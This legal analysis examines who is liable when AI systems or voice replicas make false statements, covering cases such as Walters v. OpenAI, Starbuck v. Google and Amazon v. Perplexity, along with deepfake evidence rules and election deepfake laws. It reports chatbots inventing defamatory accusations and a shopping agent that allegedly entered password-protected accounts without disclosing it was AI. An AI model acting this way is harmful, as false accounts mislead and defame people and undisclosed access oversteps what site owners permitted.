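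The ruling was a preliminary injunction, and Google could still appeal when DPA's *German court finds Google liable for false AI answers in landmark case* (2026) was published in June. The publishers wanted the statements stopped, and a German claimant doesn't have to prove fault to get an injunction, so the court didn't have to decide whether anyone at Google knew about the falsehoods when they first appeared. The court also left open whether a company must check such output before anyone complains, because the publishers had notified Google on 2 February and a similar text appeared eight days later.

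The reasoning applies well to the pension chatbot, whose company alone controls what it says. It applies less well to the voice agent, because the thief asked it to deceive, while the person searching Google only typed a name and a suspicion.

### The Beijing companion case

The Beijing Internet Court's *Top Ten Typical Cases in Five Categories* describes a replica that users and a company built together. A bookkeeping app let its users create an "AI companion", choose its name and picture, and decide whether it was a boyfriend, a brother or some other relation. Many based theirs on a public figure, whom the court calls He. They uploaded photographs of him and supplied lines for the character to say.

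The company argued that its users had done all of this. Its terms forbade them to infringe others' rights, and it had deleted the companion after He complained. This defense might have succeeded under a pure notice-and-takedown rule.

The court held the company liable anyway because of what its software did with the uploads. One algorithm sorted the companions by identity, and another recommended the He character to more users. A "training" feature invited people to submit phrases and pictures that suited his persona, and the software screened and organised them into a collection for the character. The court reasoned that a company which builds its own purposes into its rules and algorithms isn't a neutral provider of technology, so it treated this one as a provider of the infringing content. It ordered an apology and 203,000 yuan (about $30,000) in compensation. The company appealed but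 later withdrew the appeal.

The decision rests on personality rights, which cover the use of someone's name, likeness and character, so the claimant didn't have to show that the companion had said anything false or that the company had known what it would say. The test still helps to distinguish between tools. A voice cloner that processes any recording a customer supplies does much less to assemble a particular person's replica than an app that pools contributions from many users and promotes the result. The pension chatbot would be an easier case than either, because no user contributed to the impersonation.

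### *Walters v. OpenAI* and *Starbuck v. Google*

American defamation suits over chatbots have depended less on who spoke than on what the reader believed and what the company knew. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, the journalist Frederick Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit about gun rights. After several failed attempts, ChatGPT produced a summary with the false claim that someone had accused the radio host Mark Walters of embezzlement. Riehl worked out within 90 minutes that the accusation was invented. Walters sued OpenAI in Georgia and lost in May 2025.

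*AI one year on* (Tedone, 2026) explains that the court gave three independent reasons for ruling in OpenAI's favor. A reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the output as fact, because he had seen ChatGPT invent things before and had read its warnings. Walters, as a public figure, had to prove that OpenAI knew the output was false or was reckless about its truth, but he did not show even negligence. He also had no recoverable damages, because he conceded that he had suffered no actual loss. None of these reasons attributes the output to someone else or relies on Section 230.

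The first reason would seldom protect a company against someone deceived by a replica. Riehl was both the user and the reader, so OpenAI's warnings reached the person reading the output. In a replica fraud, the clerk hears a familiar voice but doesn't see the warnings shown to the thief. The pension chatbot falls between the two, since the teacher may have seen a general warning about errors but would hardly expect an error about who was advising her.

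A later Delaware ruling shows how much *Walters* depended on its evidence. Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, alleges that Google's chatbots generated false claims that he had committed crimes including sexual assault, and that one generated a statement that it had given false information about him to 2,843,917 users. In *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2026), Judge Meghan Adams of the Delaware Superior Court refused to dismiss his suit. Google relied on its disclaimers, but nothing before her showed their wording or who had seen them. She also noted that Delaware law doesn't require proof that a reader believed the statement.

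We can learn little from the case so far about whose speech a chatbot's output is. Google didn't seek dismissal under Section 230 and assumed, for the purposes of its motion, that AI output can be defamatory. Volokh and fellow law professor Jane Bambauer discussed the case in the Hoover Institution's *Can AI Libel You* (2026) and explained why they think Section 230 doesn't protect AI-generated content, but Adams didn't have to decide that.

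### *Amazon v. Perplexity*: a tool, not a person

The AI company Perplexity makes a web browser called Comet, with an AI assistant that can shop for the user. Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025, alleging that the assistant entered customers' password-protected accounts without identifying itself as AI, and that this broke the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking law. In March 2026 a trial judge ordered Perplexity to stop, reasoning that the customers' consent couldn't replace the permission Amazon had refused (Cooley, *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA*, 2026).

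The Ninth Circuit reversed that order on 4 August. The statute punishes "whoever" gains access without permission, and the judges read "whoever" to mean a person. They wrote that the assistant, however advanced, is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". The court then had to decide whether Perplexity or the customer had gained access to Amazon, and it chose the customer. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) explains that Perplexity's servers never communicated directly with Amazon's. Perplexity's servers received screenshots from the customer's computer and sent back instructions, and the customer's browser then contacted Amazon. Amazon's claim under a similar California law failed for the same reason.

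The judges also worried that, because the statute is criminal, Amazon's theory could make criminals of ordinary customers who let an assistant shop for them. Courts resolve doubts about the meaning of criminal laws in the defendant's favour. The EFF, which had filed a brief on the technical question, welcomed the result. But the ruling could cause problems for users in another case. As Techdirt points out, a person is still doing the accessing, and it is hard to work out who.

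The Ninth Circuit's Perplexity decision doesn't settle who is liable for what an AI replica does. The court wrote that it did "not address whether in other contexts, including tort claims," Perplexity could avoid liability for what its assistant does. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, stresses that the ruling is narrow. In comments on the same post, Goldman says the ruling invites courts to examine what a software company does for its users, and that at some "currently invisible line" the company itself becomes the legally relevant actor.

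The finding that software is not a person should carry over easily, since few areas of law treat it as one. It weakens the argument that a replica's lie was nobody's act, because an act carried out with a tool is normally attributed to someone. The finding that the user acted is harder to transfer, because it depended on which computer contacted Amazon. If a voice agent phones the clerk from its maker's servers, the maker can't say that its computers never contacted the victim. If the thief runs an open model at home, the maker has a better argument than Perplexity did, because none of its computers were involved.

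### Scienter when no human knew of the lie

Not knowing about the threatened lawsuit is no defense for the thief who used the voice agent. The thief ordered the central lie, that the caller was the finance chief, and wanted the clerk to act on it. Fraud law doesn't excuse someone who plans a deception and leaves the details to a helper, and there is no good reason for a more lenient rule when the helper is software.

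The gap in liability appears when the user is honest, like the fan whose chatbot of a politician, say a senator, makes up a story about a bribe. In the pension chatbot example, the honest user is also the victim. Fraud requires knowing that a statement is false or being reckless about whether it is, as does defamation of a public figure in the United States. In these examples, the fan, the teacher and the company's staff may all have been neither knowing nor reckless.

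A plaintiff can't establish the required state of mind by saying the company as a whole must have known. Adams explained in *Starbuck* that the state of mind must be "brought home" to the people responsible for the publication. She noted that there is little case law on who those people are when a machine wrote the words, and thought they might include Google's legal department, which had received Starbuck's complaints.

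Recklessness covers some cases. The Restatement (Second) of Torts treats a false statement as fraudulent if the speaker implies a basis for it that they know they don't have. An adviser who presents her replica's recommendations as her own considered opinion, knowing she will never read them, might meet that test, but a fan who labels a chatbot as fiction would not.

Negligence is the most familiar way to deal with the remaining cases, since it doesn't require proof that anyone lied. The claim failed in *Walters*, where the claimant argued that OpenAI was careless to release a product it knew would invent facts. *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, on Eric Goldman's blog, reports the court's answer that this would make the company liable however much care it took. Walters also offered no evidence of the precautions a reasonable publisher would have taken. The same post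 warns that a company as large as OpenAI more or less sets the standard by which courts will judge it.

A specific warning makes the claim much stronger. Starbuck says he wrote to Google on 31 July and 12 August 2025, and the 22 statements he is suing over all date from 14 August or later. If the letters identified the false claims and Google could have blocked them, a jury could find Google negligent and perhaps even reckless. Someone defamed for the first time has no such letters. The senator, as a public figure, also has to prove more than negligence. Politicians and celebrities are the people most likely to have chatbots made of them, so this requirement leaves a large gap in American defamation law.

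Another proposal is to attribute the system's conduct to the company that runs it. Courts already do this readily for acts, as the Munich court did when it held Google responsible for an algorithm that Google alone controlled. Attributing knowledge is harder. In *Bouck*, Judge Seeborg refused to let Meta plead ignorance just because software had screened the advertisements. Goldman thinks the judge was in effect deciding when a machine "knows" something, and that such an important question deserved closer analysis.

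Singapore's highest court faced an older version of the problem in *Quoine v. B2C2* (2020). A trading program had sold cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market price after a fault on an exchange, and the court had to decide whether the seller knew the buyers were making a mistake. Since the program could not know anything itself, the court looked at what its programmer had known, and upheld the trades. That approach suits a program that follows fixed rules, but the engineers who train a language model never consider most of the sentences it will produce, so a court that examined their knowledge would usually find none.

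A court could instead ask what information the system had retrieved. The Munich court observed that Google could have checked its overview against the sources the overview cited. If those sources contradict a claim, it seems fair to say that the company had the truth available. But a system can retrieve the right source and still misstate it, which is closer to a clerk's misreading than to a lie. Calling that fraud would expose the company to punitive damages for an error. Attributing the system's words to the company is therefore more convincing as a way to decide whose statement it was than as a substitute for proof of dishonesty.

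A plaintiff also cannot prove knowledge simply by questioning the chatbot. Starbuck alleges that Google's AI generated an admission of a "deliberate, engineered bias" against people whose politics Google's executives dislike. Adams let the allegation stand because she had to assume that his factual claims were true. The admission would be weak evidence at trial because the same system produced the accusations that he calls fabricated.

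Under **strict liability**, a company would pay for false output however careful it had been. Victims would no longer need evidence from inside the company, and the company would have a reason to reduce even errors that no outsider could identify as careless. The *Walters* court thought such a rule would make it impossible to run a large language model without facing liability for every mistake. That objection has some force because of the scale of these services. A chatbot that gave a billion answers a day and defamed someone in one of every ten million would produce 100 libels a day.

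The US Constitution also limits defamation claims. In *Gertz v. Robert Welch* (1974), the Supreme Court held that states may not impose defamation liability without fault, a rule that still applies to matters of public concern. English law has been stricter on defendants. In *Hulton v. Jones* (1910), a barrister named Artemus Jones sued a newspaper over a comic sketch about an invented churchwarden of the same name. The House of Lords upheld his damages although the newspaper said it had never heard of him. An English claimant defamed by a chatbot might therefore avoid the scienter problem, but would still have to show serious harm to reputation and establish who counts as the publisher, which Tedone calls one of the most difficult questions in the area.

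A narrower rule would fit replicas better. Courts or legislatures could apply strict liability only when a company's own system, without a user's instruction, claims to be a real person who hasn't agreed to it. A company can't check every fact its chatbot states, but it can train and instruct the chatbot not to claim anyone's identity, and test whether that works. This rule would cover the pension chatbot but not the senator's case, because the fan supplied the senator's name. The Munich remedy may be the most useful one for the senator, because an order to stop repeating the bribe story doesn't require proof that anyone knew it was false.

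## Proving whether a person or a replica acted

A court can decide who is liable for a replica's words only if it knows that a replica spoke. Suppose the company in the invented case accuses the finance chief of making the call, and the finance chief says it was a clone. The court could wrongly hold the finance chief liable for a replica's words, or wrongly excuse a finance chief who did give the order.

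Brinsa (2026), in *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription*, describes a Texas prosecution in which a confidential informant gave the federal government fabricated audiovisual material that was convincing enough to produce an indictment. The government later dropped the case, and the fabrication came out in open court only at the informant's sentencing for obstruction of justice. Nobody has established that the informant used AI, and nothing in the public record suggests that a forensic examination caught the fake.

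In 2023, in a lawsuit over a fatal crash, Tesla's lawyers would not confirm that Elon Musk had made certain recorded remarks about the company's driver-assistance system, saying he was a frequent target of deepfakes. The judge rejected this argument, reasoning that it would let famous people avoid answering for anything they had said in public.

The Canadian Judicial Council advises judges not to accept a claim that evidence is fake just because deepfake technology exists, but also not to dismiss it without considering it. They should decide the claim on the rest of the evidence (Lee, 2026, *What the Canadian Judicial Council Says About AI and Deepfake Evidence*). In *R. v. Medow* (2025), an Ontario court accepted that deepfakes are improving but rejected unsupported claims that someone had manipulated police body-camera footage.

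No rule can reduce both the risk of accepting fake recordings and the risk of rejecting genuine ones without some drawback. Making recordings harder to use as evidence protects victims of impersonation, but it also helps people who falsely claim that genuine recordings are fake.

### Who has to prove it

In a civil claim, the claimant normally has to show that its account is more likely than not true. If the company sues the finance chief over the payments, it must prove that the chief made the call, and it loses if the evidence is evenly balanced. The chief doesn't have to prove that a clone existed. Many US states set a higher standard for fraud, called clear and convincing evidence.

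Who bears the burden of proof can depend on the type of claim and the country. If the company publicly blames the finance chief and the chief sues for defamation, an American court will usually require the chief to prove that the accusation is false, which means proving that somebody else made the call. An English court would require the company to prove that the accusation is true. If nobody recorded the call, the burden of proof could decide the case.

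In a criminal trial, prosecutors must prove beyond reasonable doubt that the voice was the defendant's. A finance chief charged with theft would therefore only need to raise a realistic possibility that the voice was cloned. The mere existence of cloning tools shouldn't be enough, but evidence that the chief was on a flight at the time might be.

In a payment dispute, the bank often bears the burden of proof, as it does against American consumers under Regulation E. British and EU law also require the bank to show that the payment was properly authenticated, and under those laws a record of the customer's login or passcode isn't necessarily enough to prove that the customer agreed to it. American businesses have less protection, because Article 4A often lets the bank rely on its security procedure instead. These rules don't help the company in the original version of the case, because it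 admits that its own clerk ordered the transfers.

### How well people recognise a clone

The clerk will probably be the main witness to the call, so it matters how reliably people can tell a cloned voice from a real one. In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2024) cloned the voices of 220 people with ElevenLabs, the service used for the fake Biden call, and played short clips to 604 listeners in two experiments.

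In one experiment, 300 listeners heard single clips and judged whether each was real or AI-generated. They correctly identified 67.4% of the real voices and 60.8% of the clones, when guessing would have scored 50%. The other 304 listeners heard pairs of clips and judged whether the same person was speaking in both. When one clip was a clone of the speaker in the other, the median listener judged them to be the same person 83% of the time. The figure was 100% for two real clips of one person and 11% for two people with similar voices.

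A listener's opinion that a voice is cloned is weak evidence. Listeners judged 61% of the cloned voices to be clones, but also 33% of the real ones. If the other evidence makes a clone as likely as not, such an opinion raises the probability from 50% to only about 65%.

Listeners in real cases could do better or worse. The clips averaged about five seconds, came from a single cloning tool and featured strangers, whereas the clerk may have known the finance chief for years. But the study's listeners had heard sample clones beforehand and were concentrating on the voice, while a clerk might be concentrating on an invoice they think is overdue. Longer and unscripted clips were easier to judge, so Barrington and colleagues suggest keeping a suspicious caller talking with open-ended questions. A follow-up with 30 listeners had similar results, but it was too small to separate the effects of length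 and spontaneity.

### How well software does

The same researchers say that forensic software can be better than people at telling real voices from generated ones, though it usually analyses a recording after the call, too late to warn the clerk. (Farid co-founded a company that develops such software.) It also performs worse outside the laboratory. Deepfake-Eval-2024, a test set released in 2025, consists of material that circulated on social media or that people had submitted to a detection service. Leading open-source detectors scored 50% lower on its video and 48% lower on its audio than on older test sets. Commercial detectors did better, but not as well as human forensic analysts. Also in 2025, Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, reported that none of 16 leading detectors could reliably identify real-world deepfakes.

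Developers train detectors on the output of particular generators, and a newer generator may leave different traces. Phone networks and social media sites also compress recordings, which can erase the traces or add misleading ones. A detector's score on a clean studio file is therefore weak evidence of how it would perform on a recording of the call to the clerk.

When fakes are rare, even a good detector can flag more genuine recordings than fake ones. Suppose a company screens 10,000 recorded calls, of which 100 are fake. Its detector catches 95% of fakes (its sensitivity) and correctly clears 95% of genuine calls (its specificity). It flags 95 of the fakes, but also 495 of the 9,900 genuine calls. Only 95 of the 590 flagged calls, about 16%, are fake, so a flag alone doesn't prove that a call is fake.

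In a lawsuit, other evidence can make a recording more likely to be fake than a call picked at random from 10,000. If a faked phone number and a newly opened bank account already make a clone as likely as not, a flag from the same detector raises the probability to 95%. An expert who tells a jury that a flagged recording is 95% likely to be fake, simply because the detector is 95% accurate, is assuming that the other evidence makes a clone as likely as not and that the detector works as well on that recording as it did in testing.

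### The liar's dividend in experiments

The best experimental evidence on whether people benefit from calling a real recording fake comes from politics. For *The Liar's Dividend* (2024), Schiff, Schiff and Bueno ran five survey experiments with 15,287 American adults between February 2021 and November 2022. Each participant learned of a real scandal in which one of four former politicians, two from each party, had said something insensitive or embarrassing. All five experiments presented the scandals as text, and two also showed some participants the video.

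Participants then saw either no response or one that the researchers had written for the politician. In one version, the politician falsely called the story misinformation and stressed how hard it is to know what is true. In another, the politician also called it misinformation but blamed political opponents. The other responses were an apology and a simple denial. All participants then said how willing they would be to support, defend, vote for and donate to the politician.

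When scandals were presented as text, both false claims raised support for the politician compared with silence, by 0.17 and 0.21 standard deviations on average, a small to medium effect by the usual standards of political psychology. In the first experiment, the share of participants who opposed the politician fell from 44% to between 32% and 34%. The claims also worked better than an apology. They worked at least as well as a simple denial, so some of the benefit may come just from denying the story.

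Video was much harder to deny. Of the four effects that Schiff and colleagues measured for video, only one was statistically significant, an increase of 0.14 standard deviations in November 2022 for the claim that blamed opponents. The same claim had no significant effect in February 2021. The share of participants who had never heard of deepfakes fell from 22% to 8% between the two experiments, which might explain the change, but the later one also took place just after an election, when partisan feeling was high. The comparison between text and video is also imperfect, because the politicians called the videos deepfakes, a more specific accusation than calling a written story false.

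Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026) consider the video results inconclusive, and point out that the reassuring interpretation assumes people readily believe what they see. The data are also old, and convincing clones have become far easier to make since 2022, so a denial may sound more plausible now. None of the experiments used audio alone, which is what a company would have if it had recorded the finance chief's call.

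Lying should be harder in court than in a survey. A finance chief who blames a clone has to say so under oath, answer questions about phone records and risk prosecution for perjury. Mike Masnick writes in Techdirt that people caught on camera behaving badly do blame deepfakes, but usually without success.

### Rule 901 and the two draft rules

In US federal courts, Rule 901 of the Federal Rules of Evidence governs whether a jury may hear a disputed recording. The party offering the recording must produce enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find that it is what the party claims. The judge decides only whether the evidence meets that standard, not whether the recording is genuine.

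Under the rule, anyone who has heard a speaker before can give an opinion on whether a voice is theirs. So if the company had recorded the call, the clerk could get the recording admitted by saying that the voice was the finance chief's, even if it was a perfect clone. The finance chief could then try to persuade the jury that it was fake. A forthcoming article argues that the federal rules rest on the unstated premise that judges, jurors and lawyers can tell genuine from synthetic media well enough for the process to work (abstract in Legal Theory Blog, *Wang, Cerrone & Sevier on the Authentication Illusion*, 2026). The listening experiments suggest that this premise is doubtful for voices.

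The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which proposes changes to the federal rules, has drafted a response called Rule 901(c). As the law firm Baker Botts explains the rule, the party challenging a recording would first have to produce enough evidence to support a finding that someone had fabricated it with AI. The party offering the recording would then have to convince the judge that it was more likely than not genuine.

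Suppose the finance chief shows that a stranger's account at a cloning service contains a copy of the chief's voice. Under the draft, the company would then need stronger evidence than the clerk's recognition of the voice, such as carrier records that trace the call to the chief's own phone. Without it, the jury wouldn't hear the recording. If the chief showed only that voice clones exist, the ordinary rule would still apply.

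Esquire Solutions' *Federal Judges Set Bar for Deepfake Evidence Challenges* reports on a Federal Judicial Center survey of 931 federal judges, which suggests that an objection consisting only of the word "deepfake" would already fail in most federal courtrooms. This lends some support to the committee's decision not to publish the draft rule. UIC Law Library's *A Deepfake Evidentiary Rule (Just in Case)* explains that the committee kept the draft in reserve so it could act quickly if problems arose. But the committee can't react to fakes that nobody notices, and it learned of the Texas fabrication only because a judge mentioned it in a survey response.

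Proposed Rule 707 addresses a different problem, the reliability of a machine's conclusions. Law360 uses the example of software that analyses whether two works are similar enough to infringe copyright. If a party offered such output without an expert witness, the output would have to meet the standards for expert testimony, including sufficient data and a reliable method, reliably applied. The rule would exempt the output of basic scientific instruments.

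Rule 707 would apply if the finance chief submitted a printout from a detector that rated the call 97% likely to be fake. The chief would have to show that the detector works on compressed phone audio, for example with tests on similar recordings. The rule wouldn't apply to the recording itself, because the company would be offering it as a person's words, not a machine's conclusion.

Neither draft is in force. The public could comment on Rule 707 from August 2025 to February 2026 (Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*), and critics objected that it was too broad. In May 2026 the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules declined to recommend it for the time being, revised the text and postponed both AI questions to its next meeting (*Report to the Standing Committee*, 2026). It scheduled an October symposium on whether either rule was needed (LCJ's *Suggested Topics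 and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*). Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project. Rule 901 therefore still governs deepfake challenges in federal court at the end of 2026.

### What records can show

Investigators found the man behind the fake Biden call through emails, carriers' records and an interview, and did not have to rely on audio analysis. Records are often better evidence than the sound of a voice, but each kind can show only part of what happened.

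| Record | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Signed metadata (information attached to a file and sealed with a digital signature) | The tool or device that made the file, when it did so, and whether anyone has altered the file since | Who was using the tool or device |
| Watermark (a hidden pattern in the sound or picture itself) | That a particular maker's tool generated or altered the material | Usually the account and the person |
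| Maker's log | The account that requested the output, the time, and perhaps the exact words | Who was using the account |
| Login and payment records | The internet address, device and card behind the account | Whether their owner or a thief used them |

A watermark does not prove fraud. If the finance chief had an authorised replica, its output would carry the same mark as a thief's clone made with the same tool. Masnick complains that watermarks reduce every kind of AI use to a single question, "did this use AI at all". He is writing about text, but the point also applies to sound, since a genuine recording could carry a mark if someone altered it with an AI tool.

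The absence of a watermark does little to prove that a recording is genuine. A scammer can run an open model that adds none, and Barrington and colleagues expect scammers to move to services that don't use watermarks. Signed metadata is lost when someone plays the file over a phone line, because the line carries only the sound.

Signatures are more useful for showing that a recording is genuine. Some cameras can sign a file at the moment of capture. If the clerk's phone system did the same, the company could show that nobody had edited the recording afterwards. The signature still wouldn't prove that the finance chief was speaking, since the system would also sign a recording of a cloned voice.

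Logs matter most for authorised replicas, where everyone agrees that a replica spoke and the dispute is about who controlled it. In the example of the financial adviser, a full log would show whether she had told her replica to promise an 8% return or the model had generated the promise without her instruction. It could also show that someone logged in from an unfamiliar device shortly before the replica gave out new bank details. That would support her claim that an intruder was responsible, though she could have staged the login herself. A court can order a company to hand over its logs, but only if the company kept them.

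### Article 50 of the EU AI Act

European law now requires providers and users of AI to create some of the evidence that can help show whether a replica was used. Article 50(2) of the AI Act obliges providers of generative AI systems to mark their output in a machine-readable form and make it detectable as artificial. Article 50(4) requires those who use AI to create deepfakes to disclose that the material is artificial, with lighter rules for art and satire.

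Both duties began to apply on 2 August 2026. The final text of a later amendment, from the Council of the EU, gave makers of generators already on the market before that date until 2 December 2026 to comply with the marking duty, so the grace period has just ended. The amendment did not delay the duty to disclose deepfakes, according to Ropes & Gray's *You Talkin' to Me*.

The voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) sets out how companies can comply. About 190 organisations had signed it by the end of July 2026, according to the European Commission. The code concludes that no single marking technique is good enough in most cases, so signatories agree to use both signed metadata and a hidden watermark for audio, images and video. It doesn't name a metadata standard, but IPTC (2026), a standards body for the news media,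 says that C2PA is the only technology that meets the criteria.

The code's detection rules could help courts. Each signatory must offer a tool that checks whether its own system produced a given file. The tool must be able to issue a digitally signed, time-stamped result with a hash, or digital fingerprint, that ties it to that exact file. If the company had taped the call, a positive result would identify the maker of the cloning tool, and the company could then ask a court to order that maker to name the account holder. A negative result would at most rule out that maker's tools, and it might be wrong because a phone line can damage a watermark.

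The code is less useful to courts for identifying the person responsible. Bontcheva and colleagues encourage makers to record the system's name, the company and the time in the metadata, but to leave out privacy-sensitive information, which would normally include the user's name. Logging is optional, and the code creates no general commitment to keep users' prompts. A maker could therefore follow the code fully and still have no record of who asked for the finance chief's voice.

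## Political misinformation, satire and the limits on liability

Suppose someone posts a video in which a replica of a governor falsely says that flooding has closed every polling station in one city. Many people watch it, and some stay home. Those voters haven't lost money, which is what a fraud claim normally compensates, and they can't easily prove that the video kept them from voting. A candidate who loses by a few hundred votes can't show how many supporters believed it. The governor, the only person whose face and voice were copied, may have suffered no harm to their reputation.

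Tort law lets people sue for their own losses, but misinformation often harms many people slightly. It may also damage an election or a vaccination campaign, and no individual can sue for that damage. The New Hampshire voters who received the fake Biden call won their case only because statutes set fixed damages for each call.

American legislatures can't ban political lies outright, because the First Amendment protects many of them. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made it a crime to falsely claim military honours. Six justices agreed that a statement doesn't lose constitutional protection just because it is false. Governments can still punish lies that cause a legally recognised harm, as fraud and defamation laws do.

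### What the person copied can claim

A politician or doctor whose replica spreads a falsehood has three main claims in the United States.

| Claim | What the claimant must show | Fault required |
|---|---|---|
| Defamation | A false statement of fact that damages the claimant's reputation | Politician: knowledge of falsity, or recklessness. Doctor who isn't a public figure: usually carelessness |
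| False light | A widely publicised false portrayal that a reasonable person would find highly offensive | Politician: knowledge or recklessness. Doctor: the same in many states, carelessness in some |
| Right of publicity | Use of the claimant's identity without consent, usually for commercial advantage | None about truth, though some statutes require a knowing use |

The strict standard for public figures is easier to meet in cases about replicas than in cases about ordinary journalism, because anyone who builds a replica of a senator and writes its lines knows that the senator never spoke them. The standard mainly protects people who later share a clip of the replica believing it is real.

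A made-up quotation isn't always defamatory, however. In *Masson v. New Yorker Magazine* (1991), a psychoanalyst sued over quotations that he said a journalist had invented. The Supreme Court held that changing a speaker's words amounts to knowing falsehood only if it materially changes their meaning. A campaign can therefore reduce its risk by giving a replica words the politician really used. In October 2025 the Republican Party's Senate campaign committee posted an AI-generated video of Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, talking about a government shutdown. He had said the same words to a news outlet.

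The law of defamation also leaves room for satire. *Hustler v. Falwell* (1988) concerned a magazine's mock advertisement in which the preacher Jerry Falwell recalled a drunken encounter with his mother. A jury found that no reasonable reader would take it as fact, and the Supreme Court held that he couldn't recover damages for emotional distress either.

A false light claim can cover a portrayal that is offensive but not discreditable, such as a replica of a politician weeping over an illness they don't have. But several states, including New York, Texas and Minnesota, don't recognise the claim. The right of publicity doesn't depend on whether the portrayal is true, but it seldom applies to political speech. California's statute, for example, doesn't require consent for uses connected with news, public affairs or a political campaign.

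### A doctor's fake endorsement

Suppose a supplement seller makes a video in which a replica of a cardiologist with no public profile tells viewers to replace their blood-pressure tablets with a $60 product. Two thousand people buy it, and the seller makes a $75,000 profit on $120,000 in sales.

The cardiologist has a strong defamation claim, because the video makes her look like a doctor who gives dangerous advice for money, and the seller knew it was false. She can also claim under the right of publicity, and in many states could ask for the part of the $75,000 that came from using her likeness. The seller would argue that some customers would have bought the product anyway. Each buyer has a fraud claim for $60, and a buyer who stopped taking the tablets and had a stroke could also claim for the injury. In practice, the cardiologist and the buyers would have difficulty finding the seller.

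Suppose an activist uses the same replica to endorse a candidate for governor. Three hundred thousand people watch the video on the weekend before the election, and the candidate wins by 1,500 votes. The cardiologist has a much weaker case here, since supporting a mainstream candidate isn't disgraceful and nobody has sold anything. The losing candidate would have to show that the video changed at least 751 votes, and would still need a legal claim. The replica made the endorsement more persuasive, but that doesn't give the loser a right to sue. If the activist also used the replica to lie about the losing candidate, there might be a claim for defamation, but the same claim would exist if the activist had told the lie in their own name.

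### California's two statutes

California tried to fill this gap after a dispute over one video. On 26 July 2024 Christopher Kohls, a political commentator, posted a mock campaign advertisement in which an AI copy of Kamala Harris's voice called her "the ultimate diversity hire". He labelled it as parody, but Elon Musk shared it without saying it was parody. Governor Gavin Newsom denounced the video and signed two bills on 17 September. Kohls sued within minutes, according to *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024), a page by his lawyers at the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute.

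One of the laws, AB 2655, required large platforms to remove election deepfakes within 72 hours of a report, according to the Washington Examiner's *Court sides with Musk, X on California law restricting election-related AI deepfakes*. In August 2025 Judge John Mendez struck down the whole law because Section 230 overrode it. Adams (2025), in *Musk Wins California Free Speech Court Ruling on Digitally Altered Videos*, reports that Mendez declined to rule on free speech.

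The other law, AB 2839, applied to people who made or shared deceptive election material, and Mendez did decide that case under the First Amendment, in *Kohls v. Bonta* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California, 2025). He found that the law discriminated by viewpoint because it punished fakes likely to harm a candidate but allowed fakes that helped one. California compared AB 2839 to defamation and fraud law, but Mendez replied that defamation requires more than a likelihood of harm to someone's "electoral prospects", and that fraud requires a victim who relied on the lie. He was most troubled that anyone who received the material could sue for damages, even over a repost.

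Mendez accepted that the state had a compelling interest in honest elections, and cited the Biden call as an example of the danger. But a law that restricts political speech because of its content must also be the least restrictive way to serve that interest. He thought California could rely on fact-checking and on existing legal claims such as defamation and privacy. Relying on existing claims is unconvincing for a fake like the cardiologist's political endorsement, which may mislead thousands of voters without giving anyone a good claim.

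California's AB 2839 exempted satire only if it carried a prescribed disclaimer. Kohls's lawyers say the required text was too large to fit on his videos. Judge Mendez found the requirement an undue burden because the disclaimer would ruin the joke.

California appealed in September 2025. In January 2026 it asked the Ninth Circuit to reinstate the platform law, according to MediaPost's *Musk, Rumble And Others Battle California AG Over Deep Fake Law*. X and the other challengers responded in March. News outlets had reported no decision by early December.

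### Minnesota's criminal law

Minnesota's law is still in force because its challengers have lost on procedural grounds. Since 2023, the law has made it a crime to share a deepfake in the 90 days before an election without the consent of the person shown, if the sharer knows or has reason to know that it is fake and intends to injure a candidate or influence the result. Amendments in 2024 extended the periods covered and required state or local candidates who break the law to forfeit the nomination or office. The law protects anyone whose likeness is used, so it could cover a deepfake of the cardiologist endorsing a candidate.

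Kohls challenged this law too, together with Mary Franson, a Minnesota legislator who had shared Musk's unlabelled post. The Eighth Circuit ruled against both on 9 February 2026, as The Volokh Conspiracy's *No Preliminary Injunction in Challenge to Minnesota Election Deepfake Law* (2026) explains. The statute covers only fakes realistic enough to convince a reasonable person. Since Kohls labels his videos as parody, the court held that they aren't deepfakes under the statute, so the law didn't threaten him enough to give him standing to sue. Franson did have standing, because a reasonable person might have believed the version she shared. But she had waited 16 months to challenge a law she had voted for, so the court refused to suspend it while her case continued.

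The label therefore protects the person who made the joke, but not necessarily someone who shares it after the label is lost. Kohls argued that fear of prosecution would discourage sharing and cost him income. The court wanted evidence, and the only figure it had was more than 240,000 reposts of the Harris video.

One of the state's experts, who argued that free debate couldn't counteract deepfakes, cited a journal article that ChatGPT had made up. The trial judge excluded the expert's whole declaration, according to the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Kohls v. Ellison* (2024).

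X is challenging the same law separately. Its constitutional claims had to wait for the Kohls appeal, and in December 2025 Judge Laura Provinzino dismissed its Section 230 claim for lack of standing. MediaPost's *Judge Narrows Musk's Challenge To Minnesota Deep Fake Law* reports that she found X had not shown that it shares deepfakes intending to influence an election. X then amended its complaint, and the state has asked the court to dismiss it, arguing that X still faces no credible threat of prosecution, according to Law360's *Minn. AG Says X Lacks Standing To Challenge Deepfake Law*. The Kohls case is on hold while the court considers coordinating the two cases.

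When a court reaches the free-speech question, Minnesota will have to address the Eighth Circuit's August 2026 decision in *Minnesota Voters Alliance v. Ellison*. That case concerned a different state law, which banned knowingly false statements meant to stop people voting. A group wanted to argue that people serving the rest of a sentence outside prison cannot legally vote, and the court ordered a preliminary injunction in the group's favour. It held that false political speech gets the strongest constitutional protection, and that fraud is different because someone relies on the lie to their detriment. Neither the voting law nor the deepfake law requires such reliance.

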